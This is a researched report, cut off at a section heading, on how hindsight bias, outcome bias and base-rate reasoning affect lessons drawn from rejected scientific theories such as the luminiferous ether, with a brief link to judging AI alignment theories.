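# Hindsight bias and case selection in drawing lessons from failed scientific theories

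## What is inferred when a famous wrong theory is cited as a warning?

People who write about how far to trust scientists often cite, as a warning, a theory that experts once widely accepted and later rejected. In this report, "famous error" means a theory of this kind. One example is the luminiferous ether, a medium that nineteenth-century physicists thought filled all space and carried light waves as air carries sound. The usual argument is that physicists accepted the ether, the ether does not exist, and so experts' acceptance of a theory is weak evidence that it is true. Other examples are phlogiston, a substance that eighteenth-century chemists thought burning materials gave off, and caloric, a fluid whose flow from hot bodies into cold ones scientists took to be heat.

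The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* traces the argument to a public quarrel in Paris in the 1890s over the "bankruptcy of science". Ferdinand Brunetière, a literary editor, had asked in 1889 whether natural selection might soon be forgotten like Descartes's vortices, and Leo Tolstoy wrote in 1893 that later generations would see some of the science of the day as his own saw medieval scholasticism. The physiologist Charles Richet answered Brunetière in 1895 with counterexamples, including haemoglobin. Two researchers had declared in 1823 that almost certainly nobody would ever isolate the colouring matter of blood, but forty years later chemists had isolated and analysed it. In *What is future-proof science?*, the philosopher of science Vickers (2022) argues against the sceptics' present version, which is that scientists were sure in the past and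 then turned out to be wrong.

The question matters in practice for AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, because researchers must judge some alignment theories before they can test them. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) cite the ether as a case of unreliable human judgement and warn that an over-optimistic assessment could lead people to deploy a misaligned system before anyone caught the mistake.

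### Four steps

Written out in full, the argument needs four claims:

1. Judgement: the scientists who accepted the theory judged badly on the evidence they had.
2. Typicality: the case is typical, so that what went wrong there is a fair guide to what goes wrong elsewhere.
3. Frequency: such errors are common among accepted theories.
4. Transfer: the past rate of error applies to the present community.

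Any one of these can be false while the other three are true.

People can believe a false theory without having judged badly, but hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more foreseeable once one knows it, makes it easy to confuse being wrong with being foolish. Bowkis and colleagues say that physicists accepted the ether despite a lack of supporting evidence. Laudan (1981), in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*, describes the evidence quite differently. Ether theories of light explained reflection, refraction, interference, diffraction and polarisation. They also led to a very surprising prediction, a bright spot at the centre of the shadow of a circular disc, which experimenters then confirmed. Laudan's argument depends on the ether having been a success, so his account calls for some caution, but nobody disputes the optical results. If his account is right, good evidence led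 competent people to a false conclusion. The ether would still be a warning, but not one about poor judgement, because replacing the physicists with better judges would not have helped.

To judge whether a failed theory is typical, we need to know how it came to our attention. Nobody cites a theory as a warning if experts accepted it and it held up. It can also be unclear what a failed theory is supposed to be typical of. Vickers, in *Should we really believe scientific facts will last forever*, opens with three overturned views: that the Sun goes round the Earth, that the shape of a skull reveals mental strengths, and that continents do not drift. In the last case, many scientists fiercely opposed an idea that was right. Their error bears on how many good theories experts miss, whereas the ether bears on how many bad ones they accept.

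Even if a famous wrong theory is typical of wrong theories, it doesn't show how often accepted theories turn out to be wrong. Similarly, a passenger can't learn from a typical plane crash how many flights crash. Both questions require a base rate, the share of a whole population that has some property. For theories, the population is accepted theories and the property is being wrong, so finding the base rate means counting the accepted theories that turned out well along with the ones that did not.

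Applying the lesson of a failed theory to a new case requires choosing a reference class, the population that supplies the base rate, and this choice can greatly change the estimate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) calculates the probability that J. Doe, a randomly chosen American, died in 2000. About 2.4 million of 275 million Americans died that year, or 0.9%. Among the 16.6 million who were 75 or older, 1.36 million died, or 8.2%. If Doe is 80, both figures are correct, but the second is about nine times the first. A present-day theory in immunology likewise belongs to the class of all theories that any learned community ever accepted and to the much smaller class of theories that biologists have accepted since 1950, and there is no reason to expect the same error rate in both.

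Tolstoy saw that the argument needed this step. He wrote that his conclusion followed unless his own century was an exception, which was "a supposition we have no right to make". *Realist Ennui and the Base Rate Fallacy* (Magnus and Callender 2004) states the same assumption as an approximate equation: the share of true theories among present candidates is about the same as it was among past ones. Magnus and Callender expect scientific realists, who hold that successful theories are at least roughly true, to reject the equation. They expect realism's opponents to reply that nobody can check it without already knowing which present theories are true. Philosophers use the name "pessimistic induction" for the most general argument of this type, from the falsity of past successful theories to the probable falsity of present ones.

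### When a theory counts as accepted, and when as refuted

An accepted theory is one that most specialists in a field treat as true, or as the basis for further work, at a given time. *Scientific Method*, a textbook chapter from eCampusOntario, defines acceptance more narrowly. A community accepts a theory when it considers it the best available description of its object, uses a theory when it finds it adequate for practical work, and pursues a theory when it thinks it worth developing. Engineers use classical physics to build bridges, although physicists no longer accept it. Physicists pursue superstring theories but do not yet accept any of them, so if string theory fails, it will not have been a famous error in the sense that phlogiston was. Acceptance also varies by place and time. French natural philosophers accepted Newton's physics only in about 1740, after measurements had confirmed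 its prediction that the Earth is slightly flattened at the poles.

The textbook adds that a community can accept a theory without thinking it certainly true. This softens the judgement step somewhat, because someone who thought in 1850 that the ether was the best available account, and expected improvements, is less at fault than someone who thought the question was settled.

Consensus is a stronger condition, requiring agreement among a large majority of the relevant specialists. Definitions differ on how large that majority must be. Vickers requires at least 95% of a large, international and diverse community to be willing to call the claim a scientific fact, not just to use it in their work. *How to identify a scientific fact* (Oxford University Press, 2022), Vickers's short statement of the idea, includes continental drift and the Sun being a star among its clear cases of established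 fact. A theory can guide a whole field for decades without reaching that level of agreement.

A decisive test is an observation or experiment after which most specialists no longer think the theory can be defended. A clear example is the test of parity, the principle that the mirror image of any physical process is also possible and equally likely. Physicists in the early 1950s firmly believed it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Discovery of Parity Nonconservation* recounts that Tsung-Dao Lee and Chen Ning Yang reviewed the evidence in 1956. They found plenty for the strong nuclear force and electromagnetism, but none for the weak interaction, which governs some kinds of radioactive decay, because nobody had tested parity there. Chien-Shiung Wu and her collaborators then lined up the spins of radioactive cobalt-60 nuclei and counted the electrons that came out in each direction.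 More came out against the spin than along it. A mirror would reverse this preference, so the mirror image of the decay does not occur in nature. Two other experiments reported parity violation at the same time, and the results convinced the physicists who heard them.

Franklin (2005) calls the test of parity conservation perhaps the clearest crucial experiment in the history of physics, but notes that earlier experiments had already shown the violation without anyone noticing, including the people who ran them. The date given to a decisive test is therefore when specialists changed their minds, which can be well after the data first existed. Parity conservation is also a better example than the ether of belief going beyond the evidence, at least for the weak interaction.

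The ether theory has no such clear date of refutation. Popular accounts choose 1887, when Albert Michelson and Edward Morley failed to detect the Earth's motion through the ether. But according to Allchin, in *Crucial Tests?*, neither the experimenters nor their contemporaries treated the result as a test of whether the ether existed. Michelson and Morley could report only that the Earth's speed relative to the ether was less than a sixth of the Earth's own velocity. That was evidence against one account of how the ether moved, but not against a rival account. By 1895 Hendrik Lorentz and others were proposing ways to reconcile the result with the ether, such as supposing that bodies contract as they move through it. In 1925 another experimenter, D. C. Miller, announced that he had found an ether wind after all, and Michelson thought it worth checking again. The philosopher of science Imre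 Lakatos notes in his account of the episode that the physicists in Miller's audience stayed with Einstein. By then, it seems, most specialists had abandoned the ether, though no single experiment had persuaded them to. Lakatos thought this was the normal pattern, with dramatic results becoming visible "only with hindsight". Parity looks like an exception, perhaps because the 1957 experiments contradicted one principle and left most of the surrounding physics unchanged.

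### What "wrong" means

People call theories wrong in at least three senses, and the error rate depends heavily on which of them they have in mind.

A theory may be false in every part, but such theories are hard to find. Humoral medicine, which blamed illness on an imbalance among four bodily fluids, comes about as close as any theory that educated people believed for centuries.

More often, a theory is false because the thing it is mainly about does not exist, as with ether, phlogiston and caloric. Quite a lot of the theory can still survive. Augustin Fresnel was working with the ether when he derived equations for how much light a boundary between two media reflects. The same equations appear in electromagnetic theory, with a different account of what is vibrating. In 1900, Henri Poincaré used this example against people who talked of the bankruptcy of science, arguing that the relations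 the equations express last through a change of theory.

A superseded theory may still be approximately true, as Newton's theory of gravity is. The point where Mercury is closest to the Sun shifts slowly from orbit to orbit. Newton's law, applied to the pull of the other planets, accounts for 531 arcseconds of that shift per century, and general relativity explains the small remainder. Einstein also insisted that the new theory reduce to Newton's law as a limiting case.

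If "wrong" means anything short of exactly true, the base rate of wrong theories approaches 100%. The philosopher William Newton-Smith, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, thought the record supported the view that any theory will be found false within about 200 years. He also thought this was compatible with theories getting steadily nearer the truth. Someone who counts Newton's theory as wrong to reach a high rate of error, and then cites the ether, which does not exist, as an example of error, is using "wrong" in two senses. Neither the rate nor the example supports the conclusion that a given present theory may be about something that does not exist.

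### Which probability?

The frequency step is a claim about a conditional probability. P(A | B), read "the probability of A given B", is the share of B cases that are also A cases:

P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B)

The order of the letters matters. In 2000, 8.2% of Americans aged 75 or older died, and 57% of the Americans who died were 75 or older. Both percentages have the same numerator, the 1.36 million deaths in that age group.

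Bayes' rule connects the two orders. In words, the probability of a hypothesis given some evidence is its probability beforehand, multiplied by how probable the hypothesis makes the evidence, and divided by how probable the evidence was in any case. For theories and experts:

P(wrong | accepted) = P(accepted | wrong) × P(wrong) / P(accepted)

Here P(wrong) is the share of wrong theories among all the candidates that experts considered, including those they turned down.

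P(accepted | wrong) and P(wrong | accepted) can be very different, as an example from Magnus and Callender shows. One person in 1,000 has a disease, and a test catches every case but gives a false alarm for 5% of healthy people. Out of 1,000 people, about 51 test positive, and only one of them is ill. The test is still good, since a positive result multiplies the odds of illness by 20. In the case of theories, experts are the test, acceptance is the positive result, and being right is the disease. If right theories are rare among the candidates, most accepted theories can be wrong even though experts reject 95% of the wrong ones.

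The bare argument about the ether has two possible conclusions. One is that accepted theories are often wrong, which is a claim about P(wrong | accepted). The other is that acceptance is weak evidence, which is a claim about how much more likely experts are to accept a right theory than a wrong one. The first can be true when the second is false, as their counterparts are in the disease example.

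A further use of famous errors is to look for warning signs: features, such as elegance or a lack of tests, that supposedly mark out theories likely to be wrong. Bayes' rule has a convenient form for this in terms of odds, the probability that something is so divided by the probability that it is not. Among accepted theories,

odds of wrong, given the sign = odds of wrong × P(sign | wrong) / P(sign | right)

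Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of accepted theories prove wrong and that 80% of those are elegant. If 80% of the theories that prove right are also elegant, the ratio of the two rates is 1, and elegance doesn't help predict whether a theory is wrong. If only 20% of the right ones are elegant, the ratio is 4, and an elegant theory has about a 31% chance of being wrong.

| Quantity | What one would have to count | What a list of famous errors supplies |
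|---|---|---|
| P(accepted \| wrong) | All wrong candidates, including those experts rejected | Only wrong theories that experts accepted |
| P(wrong \| accepted) | All accepted theories, including those that held up | Only accepted theories that failed |
| P(sign \| wrong) / P(sign \| right) | The sign in accepted theories of both kinds | Possibly the top half |

A list of famous wrong theories includes only theories that were accepted and later judged wrong. Laudan listed twelve once-successful theories whose central entities, according to current science, do not exist. Even if all twelve count as accepted theories that failed, the list doesn't show how often accepted theories fail. The failure rate would be 50% if these were the only failures among 24 accepted theories, but 1% if they were the only failures among 1,200. The list does show that the rate is above zero, which is enough to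 refute the claim that experts are infallible.

A list of famous errors might help estimate only the warning-sign ratio, and only its numerator. The share of listed theories that had the sign is a rough estimate of P(sign | wrong) if the compiler did not choose the cases for having the sign and if somebody checks for it in what people wrote before each theory failed. The denominator has to be estimated from accepted theories that held up, which the list does not include.

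## How much does knowing the outcome distort judgement of the past?

Anyone who now calls the ether's supporters bad judges already knows that the ether does not exist. Since the 1970s, psychologists have measured how knowing an outcome affects people's judgement. They have mostly studied wars, elections, medical cases and trivia questions, and hardly ever scientific theories, so their results apply to famous scientific errors only by analogy. In these studies, hindsight bias often adds around ten percentage points to people's estimates of how likely an outcome looked beforehand. An error of that size can make a reasonable bet look careless, but it is too small to make a well-supported theory look like an obvious blunder.

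### The first experiments

In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff 2003, first published in 1975), students at two Israeli universities read a passage of about 150 words on an event they were unlikely to know. One passage described the British campaign of 1814 against the Gurkhas of Nepal. The Gurkhas had only some 12,000 men, but they were brave and knew the mountains, while the older British commanders were used to fighting on plains. The students then used the passage to estimate the probability of each of four possible outcomes.

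One group got no further information. Each of four other groups read an extra sentence stating one of the outcomes as fact, so three of the four groups read something false. These are the average estimates from the students who did the task in English:

| Outcome | Estimate by students told nothing | Estimate by students told it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory (the true outcome) | 33.8% | 57.2% |
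| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate, no peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff also used passages about a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967 and about two psychotherapy patients, and tested two of the four passages on two sets of students. In all 24 comparisons, the students who had read that an outcome happened thought it more probable. The average rise was 10.8 percentage points, with a range from 3.6 to 23.4, so the Gurkha figures are on the high side. Reading that an outcome happened roughly doubled the odds students gave it, and doubling the odds raises a 20% chance to 33%. Only 2.1% of the students who had read an outcome called it inevitable by giving it a probability of 100%.

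Knowing the outcome also changed which facts seemed important. The passage mentioned that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who thought the British had won rated the relevance of this fact at 5.78 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.11 for students who thought the Gurkhas had won and 4.28 for students given no outcome. A historian of science who knows that a theory failed may likewise write an account that is correct in every fact but picks out the troubling observations and passes over the successful predictions.

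Judging an outcome more probable after learning that it happened isn't always a mistake, as Fischhoff acknowledged. Suppose a judge knows of four indistinguishable wars, two of which the Gurkhas won, and then hears that they won a fifth. The judge should now put their chance of winning such a war above 50%. The first experiment allowed for this kind of learning, because it asked how probable the outcomes were and did not tell anyone to ignore the outcome they had read.

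Two further experiments removed the ambiguity. In one, 80 new students read the passages with an outcome attached and answered as they would have done without knowing it. On average, they rated that outcome 9.2 points more probable than students who really had not known it. In the other, 94 students guessed how students elsewhere who did not know the outcome had answered. Those who knew an outcome put its probability 8.7 points higher than those who made the same guess without knowing one. Neither figure was significantly smaller than the original 10.8, so the instruction to ignore the outcome had almost no effect. Fischhoff concluded that people either do not notice how the knowledge has affected them or cannot undo the effect. Of the three tasks, guessing what uninformed people thought is the closest to asking what a physicist of 1880 should have made of the ether.

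In another study, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth tested memory directly. Shortly before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, they asked people to estimate the chances of various events, such as a meeting between Nixon and Chairman Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, the same people tried to recall their estimates. They remembered their estimates as higher than they had been for events they believed had happened, and lower for events they believed had not. The original forecasts had contained many surprises, because events rated very unlikely happened too often, but the remembered forecasts contained almost none.

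In *On the psychology of experimental surprises* (1977), Paul Slovic and Fischhoff studied hindsight bias in judgements of scientific results. They began with a complaint familiar to researchers, that a study's results were so predictable that nobody needed to run it. Their participants read the designs of experiments, and some also learned the result of the first trial. Those who knew the result thought it more likely to recur in further trials. The bias therefore affects expectations about future data as well as views of the past. However, judging single results, as the participants did, is very different from judging a theory with decades of evidence behind it.

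### How large is the effect?

In *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004) combined 95 studies and found an average effect size, d, of 0.39. This means that the average estimates of people who knew the outcome and people who didn't differed by 0.39 standard deviations, a measure of how widely individual answers vary. If individual estimates have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, that is a shift of about 8 points. About 65% of people who know the outcome would then give an estimate above the average of those who don't, compared with 50% if the knowledge had no effect.

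The same d can correspond to different shifts in probability. *I knew it all along* (von der Beck, 2018) reports a pilot study in which people read invented newspaper cuttings about a dam in Spain. Those who weren't told the outcome gave a collapse a 6.1% chance on average, while those who also read that the dam had collapsed gave it 15.6%. The difference of 9.5 points is slightly below Fischhoff's average, but d is about 1 because answers within each group varied little. The distortion is bigger than the doubling in Fischhoff's experiments when measured by odds, since the odds of a collapse nearly tripled.

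In an earlier meta-analysis, *The hindsight bias*, Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991) pooled 122 studies and found a correlation of 0.17 between knowing the outcome and people's estimates, equivalent to a d of about 0.35. They called this effect small and calculated that, depending on the task and the information, the bias might change nobody's decision, or at most the decisions of between 7% and 27% of people.

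Both meta-analyses found larger effects for almanac questions, such as how many keys a piano has, than for other material. In Guilbault and colleagues' analysis, the other material was real events and case histories, so the overall average probably overstates the effect for a historical episode.

Recent attempts to repeat Fischhoff's work have produced different results. In *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021) ran very close replications of two of the classic experiments. They repeated the experiment in which people try to answer as if they did not know the outcome with 890 participants, and found an effect size (d) of 0.60. They also repeated Slovic and Fischhoff's test of whether a known result seems more likely to recur, with 608 participants. FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises*, an entry in a public register of replications,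 gives the effect size for that replication as 0.40.

Seda, Fatori and Batistuzzo (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, ran a preregistered replication of the first of those experiments with 431 people in Brazil. They found no significant difference between people who knew the outcome and people who didn't. An exploratory analysis pooling all their comparisons gave an effect size of d = 0.12. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, the register entry for the original study, lists a second failed replication from 2024, but both replications also looked at depressive symptoms and may belong to the same project.

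The two teams repeated the same experiment, and the known differences are the population, the sample size and the Brazilian team's additional questions about mood and background. Sample size is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because even if Seda and colleagues had split their participants into five equal groups, a true effect of 0.60 would have shown up in a comparison of two groups more than nine times in ten. Fischhoff chose events that students would understand but not already know about. This is a guess, but a colonial war in Nepal may not meet both conditions equally well everywhere. Averaging the two results, weighted by sample size, gives a d of about 0.44, close to the meta-analyses' estimates.

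One failed replication also matters less when many other designs have found the bias. Fischhoff's own review, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), describes findings from a wide variety of experimental and real-world settings. It lists patent evaluation, clinical diagnosis and historical analysis among the practical problems where other disciplines have implicated the bias. An effect size (d) of 0.3 to 0.5 seems a fair estimate for judgements of events, which is 6 to 10 percentage points if answers have a standard deviation of 20 points.

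Specialists may be no less prone to hindsight bias than students. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham found less bias among people familiar with the task, but Guilbault and colleagues later used a tighter definition of expertise and found no relation between expertise and bias. In *Hindsight Bias*, Roese and Vohs (2012) conclude that expertise may help in some circumstances but gives no general protection.

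### What the knowledge changes

Roese and Vohs distinguish three levels of hindsight bias. Memory distortion is misremembering one's own earlier judgement, as in "I said it would happen". Inevitability is the belief that the event had to happen, given the circumstances. Foreseeability is the belief that one knew, or could have known, that it would happen.

Different measures of hindsight bias can move in opposite directions. In *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, participants rated an outcome before and after learning it. Their memory of what they had expected shifted 7.2 points towards the outcome, which is the usual bias, but they rated the outcome 12.6 points less foreseeable and 8.5 points less inevitable.

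A modern reader never made a forecast about the ether and so cannot misremember one, which means the Nixon study is not direct evidence about such readers. Hindsight can still give them two separate impressions, that the theory was bound to fail and that its supporters could have seen this. An astronomer may think that, given how the world is, experiments were bound to rule out a false theory eventually, and also accept that nobody in 1850 had a way of knowing this would happen to the ether.

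Both impressions depend heavily on having an explanation. *Looking Backward and Forward on Hindsight Bias* (Bernstein, Aßfalg and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment in which participants read about a fictional battle between two armies and then learned who won. Some also learned a relevant fact about the winners, such as that they had better discipline, and others an irrelevant one, such as that they had begun by marching west. Only the relevant fact produced hindsight bias. When the better-disciplined army lost, the bias reversed, and participants thought an uninformed person would have been even more likely to expect it to win.

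Famous errors usually come with a good explanation. A textbook that introduces the ether, for example, normally also describes which experiments caused it trouble and what replaced it. Roese and Vohs report that the more coherent the story, the larger the hindsight bias, partly because people tend to connect an outcome to one or two causes and forget how many other outcomes the same causes could have led to. Someone who knows only that physicists dropped the ether might therefore judge them more fairly than someone who has read a neat account of why. Nobody seems to have tested this with scientific theories.

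On a more charitable view, the bias is a side effect of learning. Kreis, Hermann and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating*, set out to replicate an experiment in which people misremembered their estimates for some objects after learning the true values of other objects in the same domain. The people who did this had also become better at estimating new objects. Updating beliefs is useful, but it may make people lose track of their old ones. For Roese and Vohs, whether people are making an error depends on how they use the new knowledge. A doctor who sees a tumour on a new X-ray should use it to treat the patient, but should not conclude that a colleague ought to have seen the tumour on an earlier X-ray where it was invisible. Likewise, a physicist today should reject the ether, but should not use that knowledge to judge the people who accepted it.

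### Outcome bias

Hindsight bias distorts estimates of what people could have known. Even when such an estimate is correct, outcome bias can distort the judgement of their decision. For example, a surgeon might recommend an operation that 5% of patients do not survive. Assessors who are told this figure don't need to reconstruct it. If they still rate the recommendation worse when the patient dies, they are showing outcome bias.

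Jonathan Baron and John Hershey demonstrated outcome bias in 1988 by having people evaluate decisions with different outcomes. Bernstein and colleagues note that some psychologists treat it as another name for hindsight bias, but the two distort judgements of famous errors in different ways. Archival work on what scientists knew at the time would not correct outcome bias. A historian might read every optical paper of the 1840s, conclude that the evidence for the ether was excellent, and still think less of the physicists because they were wrong.

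Gilad Feldman, who also worked on the replications with Chen, took part in a preregistered replication of Baron and Hershey's study. The effect was between 0.77 and 1.1, compared with 0.21 to 0.53 in the original. The figures are not strictly comparable because the original compared answers from the same people, while the replication compared separate groups. The bias persisted, at 0.64, even among participants who said that outcomes should not count when people evaluate decisions. That estimate is imprecise, but its interval, from 0.21 to 1.08, is entirely above zero.

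On these figures, outcome bias is at least as big a problem as hindsight bias for anyone judging past scientists, although people discussing failed theories have given it much less attention.

### Does the bias get into written accounts?

Most people know famous errors from books and articles, whose writers can check sources and correct one another. Aileen Oeberst, Ina von der Beck and colleagues used Wikipedia, which stores every past version of its articles, to test whether such writing shows hindsight bias. Their study, published in 2018 and included in von der Beck's thesis, covered 33 events: elections, official decisions, personal decisions, disasters, sports events and scientific discoveries. For each event they took three versions of a German-language article: the last from before the event, the first to mention it, and the one in place eight weeks later. Ten coders who did not know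 the study's purpose rated how strongly each version suggested that the event would happen.

The ratings rose only for disasters, and only in the version from eight weeks later. Articles in the other five categories showed no significant change. A computer count of words that the researchers associated with hindsight rose slightly across all the articles, from 3.15% to 3.49% of the text, but this measure is doubtful because it combined words of certainty, such as "always", with words of tentativeness, such as "maybe", which seem to be opposites.

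*Wikipedia outperforms individuals when it comes to hindsight bias* (Oeberst, von der Beck and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up study, supports the more favourable reading. People surveyed before and after a state election showed the usual bias. Other participants rated the versions of the Wikipedia article from before and after the vote, and their ratings showed no bias, with substantial statistical support for the absence of an effect.

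This should only partly reassure readers of the history of science. The 2018 sample included scientific discoveries, among them the evidence for the Higgs boson, and showed no hindsight bias for them. But each category had only five or six events, and the discoveries were successes. A theory's collapse may be more like a disaster, because writers want to explain how it could have happened, and searching for causes seems to produce the bias. Eight weeks is also a short time compared with the century or more over which writers have retold the story of the ether.

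In later laboratory experiments, the team found that the bias can pass from authors to texts to readers. They gave 176 participants the cuttings about the fictitious dam, explained Wikipedia's rules on neutrality and sources, and had them write an encyclopedia article. Independent raters then scored how strongly each article suggested a coming disaster. On a five-point scale, articles averaged 2.49 when their authors knew of the collapse and 1.92 when they did not. Groups of three did no better than people writing alone. In another experiment, reading a biased article about a real accident at a Siberian power station increased hindsight bias even in readers who already knew about the accident. Someone who learns about a famous error from a slanted account may therefore add the author's bias to their own.

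Fewer studies have looked at how scientists view their own results. Rubin's *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias* reports a 2026 study by Hartmut Blank and colleagues of 351 researchers presenting posters at conferences. Some had preregistered their work, which means recording the hypotheses and analysis plan before seeing the data. Advocates argue that preregistration protects researchers from believing they had expected whatever they found. If so, those who had preregistered should have found their results less expected. The correlation between preregistration and how expected the results seemed was −0.01. Blank and colleagues took this as a sign that psychologists had overestimated how general hindsight bias is. That is possible, but the study did not measure whether either group was biased, and the result would look the same if both were equally biased.

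### What helps?

Warning people about hindsight bias does very little to reduce it. In 1977, Fischhoff told participants about the bias and instructed them to avoid it, but they still showed it. In his 2025 review, he found no discernible effect of warnings in the research since 1977. Guilbault and colleagues found that the bias was no smaller in studies that used any manipulation meant to reduce it than in other studies. A writer who acknowledges the benefit of hindsight before explaining why the ether was a mistake has probably not corrected for the bias.

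Arguing for the outcome that did not happen works somewhat better. Roese and Vohs describe an experiment in which physicians read about a patient's symptoms, learned the correct diagnosis and then estimated how likely each candidate diagnosis had been. Some first had to give a reason why each candidate might be true, which reduced the bias but did not eliminate it. The technique can backfire if people are asked for too many reasons. Those asked for ten find the task hard and take the difficulty as evidence that the alternative was never plausible, so Roese and Vohs recommend stopping at two or three. For the ether, this would mean writing down two good reasons a physicist in 1850 had for expecting the theory to last before deciding whether that physicist was careless.

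Roese and Vohs call this method consistently effective, which is hard to reconcile with Guilbault and colleagues' finding. This may be because the meta-analysis grouped it with warnings and other weak remedies. According to Bernstein and colleagues, one intervention, telling people that the answer they learned was wrong, removes the bias completely. It is of no use when the answer is right.

A record made before the outcome lets others check what someone expected, and how confidently, without relying on anyone's memory. Fischhoff and Beyth could show that people misremembered their forecasts about Nixon only because the researchers had kept the originals. Blank's result suggests that such a record may not change how predictable the outcome feels to the person who made it.

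## Were believers in a failed theory judging badly at the time?

For the ether, a good record from before the outcome exists. In 1878, nine years before Michelson and Morley's experiment, the physicist James Clerk Maxwell wrote an encyclopedia article on the evidence for the ether and the problems with it. The article can help to settle whether physicists judged badly, but people who cite a failed theory often run together three different verdicts:

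- The theory was false.
- Belief in it was unjustified on the evidence then available.
- The community had a poor way of judging theories.

People who judge well will still accept some false theories. Suppose a community accepts theories only when the evidence makes them 90% likely to be true. Even if it weighs the evidence perfectly, about one accepted theory in ten will be false, and picking out that one afterwards shows nothing about how well the community judges. In a single case, the only evidence of how reliably the community judges is whether the theory was justified at the time and whether the community's methods were sound.

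The verdict on an individual can also differ from the verdict on the community. A young physicist in 1955 who believed in parity conservation because every senior colleague did was probably justified, but the community had failed to notice that nobody had tested the principle in weak interactions. Conversely, an individual may be unreasonable and still useful to a community that judges well overall. *For Those Condemned to Study the Past*, a psychological report on historical judgement, cites philosophers who think science often needs people who refuse to abandon theories that the evidence seems to contradict.

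### What a physicist knew in 1880

The case for the ether began with interference. If an experimenter splits a beam of light, sends the halves along different paths and reunites them on a screen, some places go dark that either half would light up on its own. Maxwell, in *Ether*, reasoned that two bodies cannot annihilate each other, so light cannot be a substance. He concluded that it must be a process in a substance, and that the process in one half of the beam can be the exact opposite of the process in the other. Beams polarised at right angles do not interfere, so the process must also have a direction, at right angles to the ray. Because light takes time to travel, energy that has left the Sun but not yet reached the Earth has to be somewhere, and Maxwell placed it in the ether.

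The wave theory had also passed difficult tests. Siméon Denis Poisson, an opponent who thought that light consists of particles, was judging Fresnel's entry for a French Academy prize in 1818. He showed that the theory predicted a bright spot in a disc's shadow, which seemed absurd, but François Arago did the experiment and found the spot.

Fresnel also proposed in 1818 that moving transparent matter carries light along with a fraction of its own speed:

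fraction = 1 − 1/n²

Here n is the refractive index, a measure of how much the material slows light. Water has an index of about 1.33, so light travelling with a stream of water should gain about 43% of the water's speed. For air, the fraction is almost zero. Hippolyte Fizeau tested this in 1851 by sending light through moving water. The light went faster with the current than against it, but by less than the full speed of the water, and the effect disappeared when he used air. *The Optics and Electrodynamics of Moving Bodies* (Janssen and Stachel, 2004) reports that physicists had previously used Fresnel's fraction only to explain why they failed to see other effects, and that Fizeau's experiment was therefore the first direct demonstration of it.

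By 1880, work on electricity had added further evidence. Maxwell had calculated how fast an electromagnetic disturbance should travel, using only electrical measurements, and the result matched the speed of light to within the spread of the measurements. He took this agreement as a strong reason to think that light and electromagnetism shared one medium. His theory also linked a material's refractive index to its response to an electric field. Ludwig Boltzmann measured that response along the three axes of a sulphur crystal and got 4.77, 3.97 and 3.81, compared with the 4.58, 3.89 and 3.59 implied by the refractive indices.

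Nobody had a good alternative to the ether. The particle theory easily explained aberration, a small yearly shift in the apparent positions of stars due to the Earth's motion, but it had trouble with interference. Every familiar wave travelled through a medium, and nobody had worked out a theory of light waves without one. The competing theories differed over how the ether moved. In *Hypotheses on Luminous Ether*, Fizeau named Fresnel, Doppler, Stokes and Challis among those who had tried to explain aberration with waves.

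There were serious difficulties, and specialists knew about them:

| Difficulty in 1880 | Best available reply |
|---|---|
| An elastic solid should also carry waves that vibrate along their direction of travel, but light showed no sign of them | Assume that the ether is incompressible, or adopt Maxwell's electromagnetic theory, which has no such waves |
| Reflection and double refraction (the splitting of light by some crystals) seemed to need different directions of vibration | Maxwell's theory used one direction for both |
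| Experiments with prisms did not reveal the Earth's motion through the ether | Fresnel's fraction would hide the effect |
| Fresnel explained his fraction by saying that matter drags some ether along, which required a different amount of ether for each colour | Keep the formula and leave the mechanism open |
| The Earth moves through a supposedly solid medium without disturbing it | George Stokes suggested that the Earth drags the nearby ether along, but this made aberration harder to explain |
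| Magnetism seemed to require tiny vortices in the ether that never ran down | None |

Maxwell had done one of the prism experiments himself. He sent light through three prisms and back, first along the Earth's direction of motion and then against it, at different times of year, and saw no change. Another possible test was to time light on a round trip between two places on the Earth. The Earth moves at about one ten-thousandth of the speed of light, and the change in travel time depends on the square of that ratio, so it would be only one part in a hundred million. Maxwell thought this far too small to detect.

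He also knew that earlier ethers had a bad record. People had invented them for planets to swim in and to carry sensations around the body, he wrote, "till all space had been filled three or four times over with aethers". He thought the ether proposed to carry light had survived because newly discovered phenomena kept adding to the evidence for it.

Accepting the ether in 1880 was therefore reasonable, but Maxwell wrote that "there can be no doubt" that a material substance fills the space between the stars. This was too confident even by the standards of the time. His evidence supported the equations of light better than it supported a substance, and he had himself said that the basic wave equation did not determine the nature of the process. To get from the process to a substance, he had to assume that every process goes on in something.

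Physicists who believed in the ether had evidence for it, in the ordinary sense of the word, though the evidence was indirect. The claim that they had none is common, and also turns up in writing on AI alignment. Scientific American's *Research in Reverse* (2025), for example, says that nobody had ever detected any evidence of the ether but most scientists firmly believed in it. Nobody had detected the ether directly, for example by measuring the Earth's speed through it, but in 1880 the evidence for atoms was indirect too. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, major scientists who had doubted atoms accepted them only after work by Albert Einstein and Jean Perrin in the first decade of the twentieth century. A rule against believing in anything not directly detected would have excluded atoms as well as the ether.

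### What changed in 1887 and 1905

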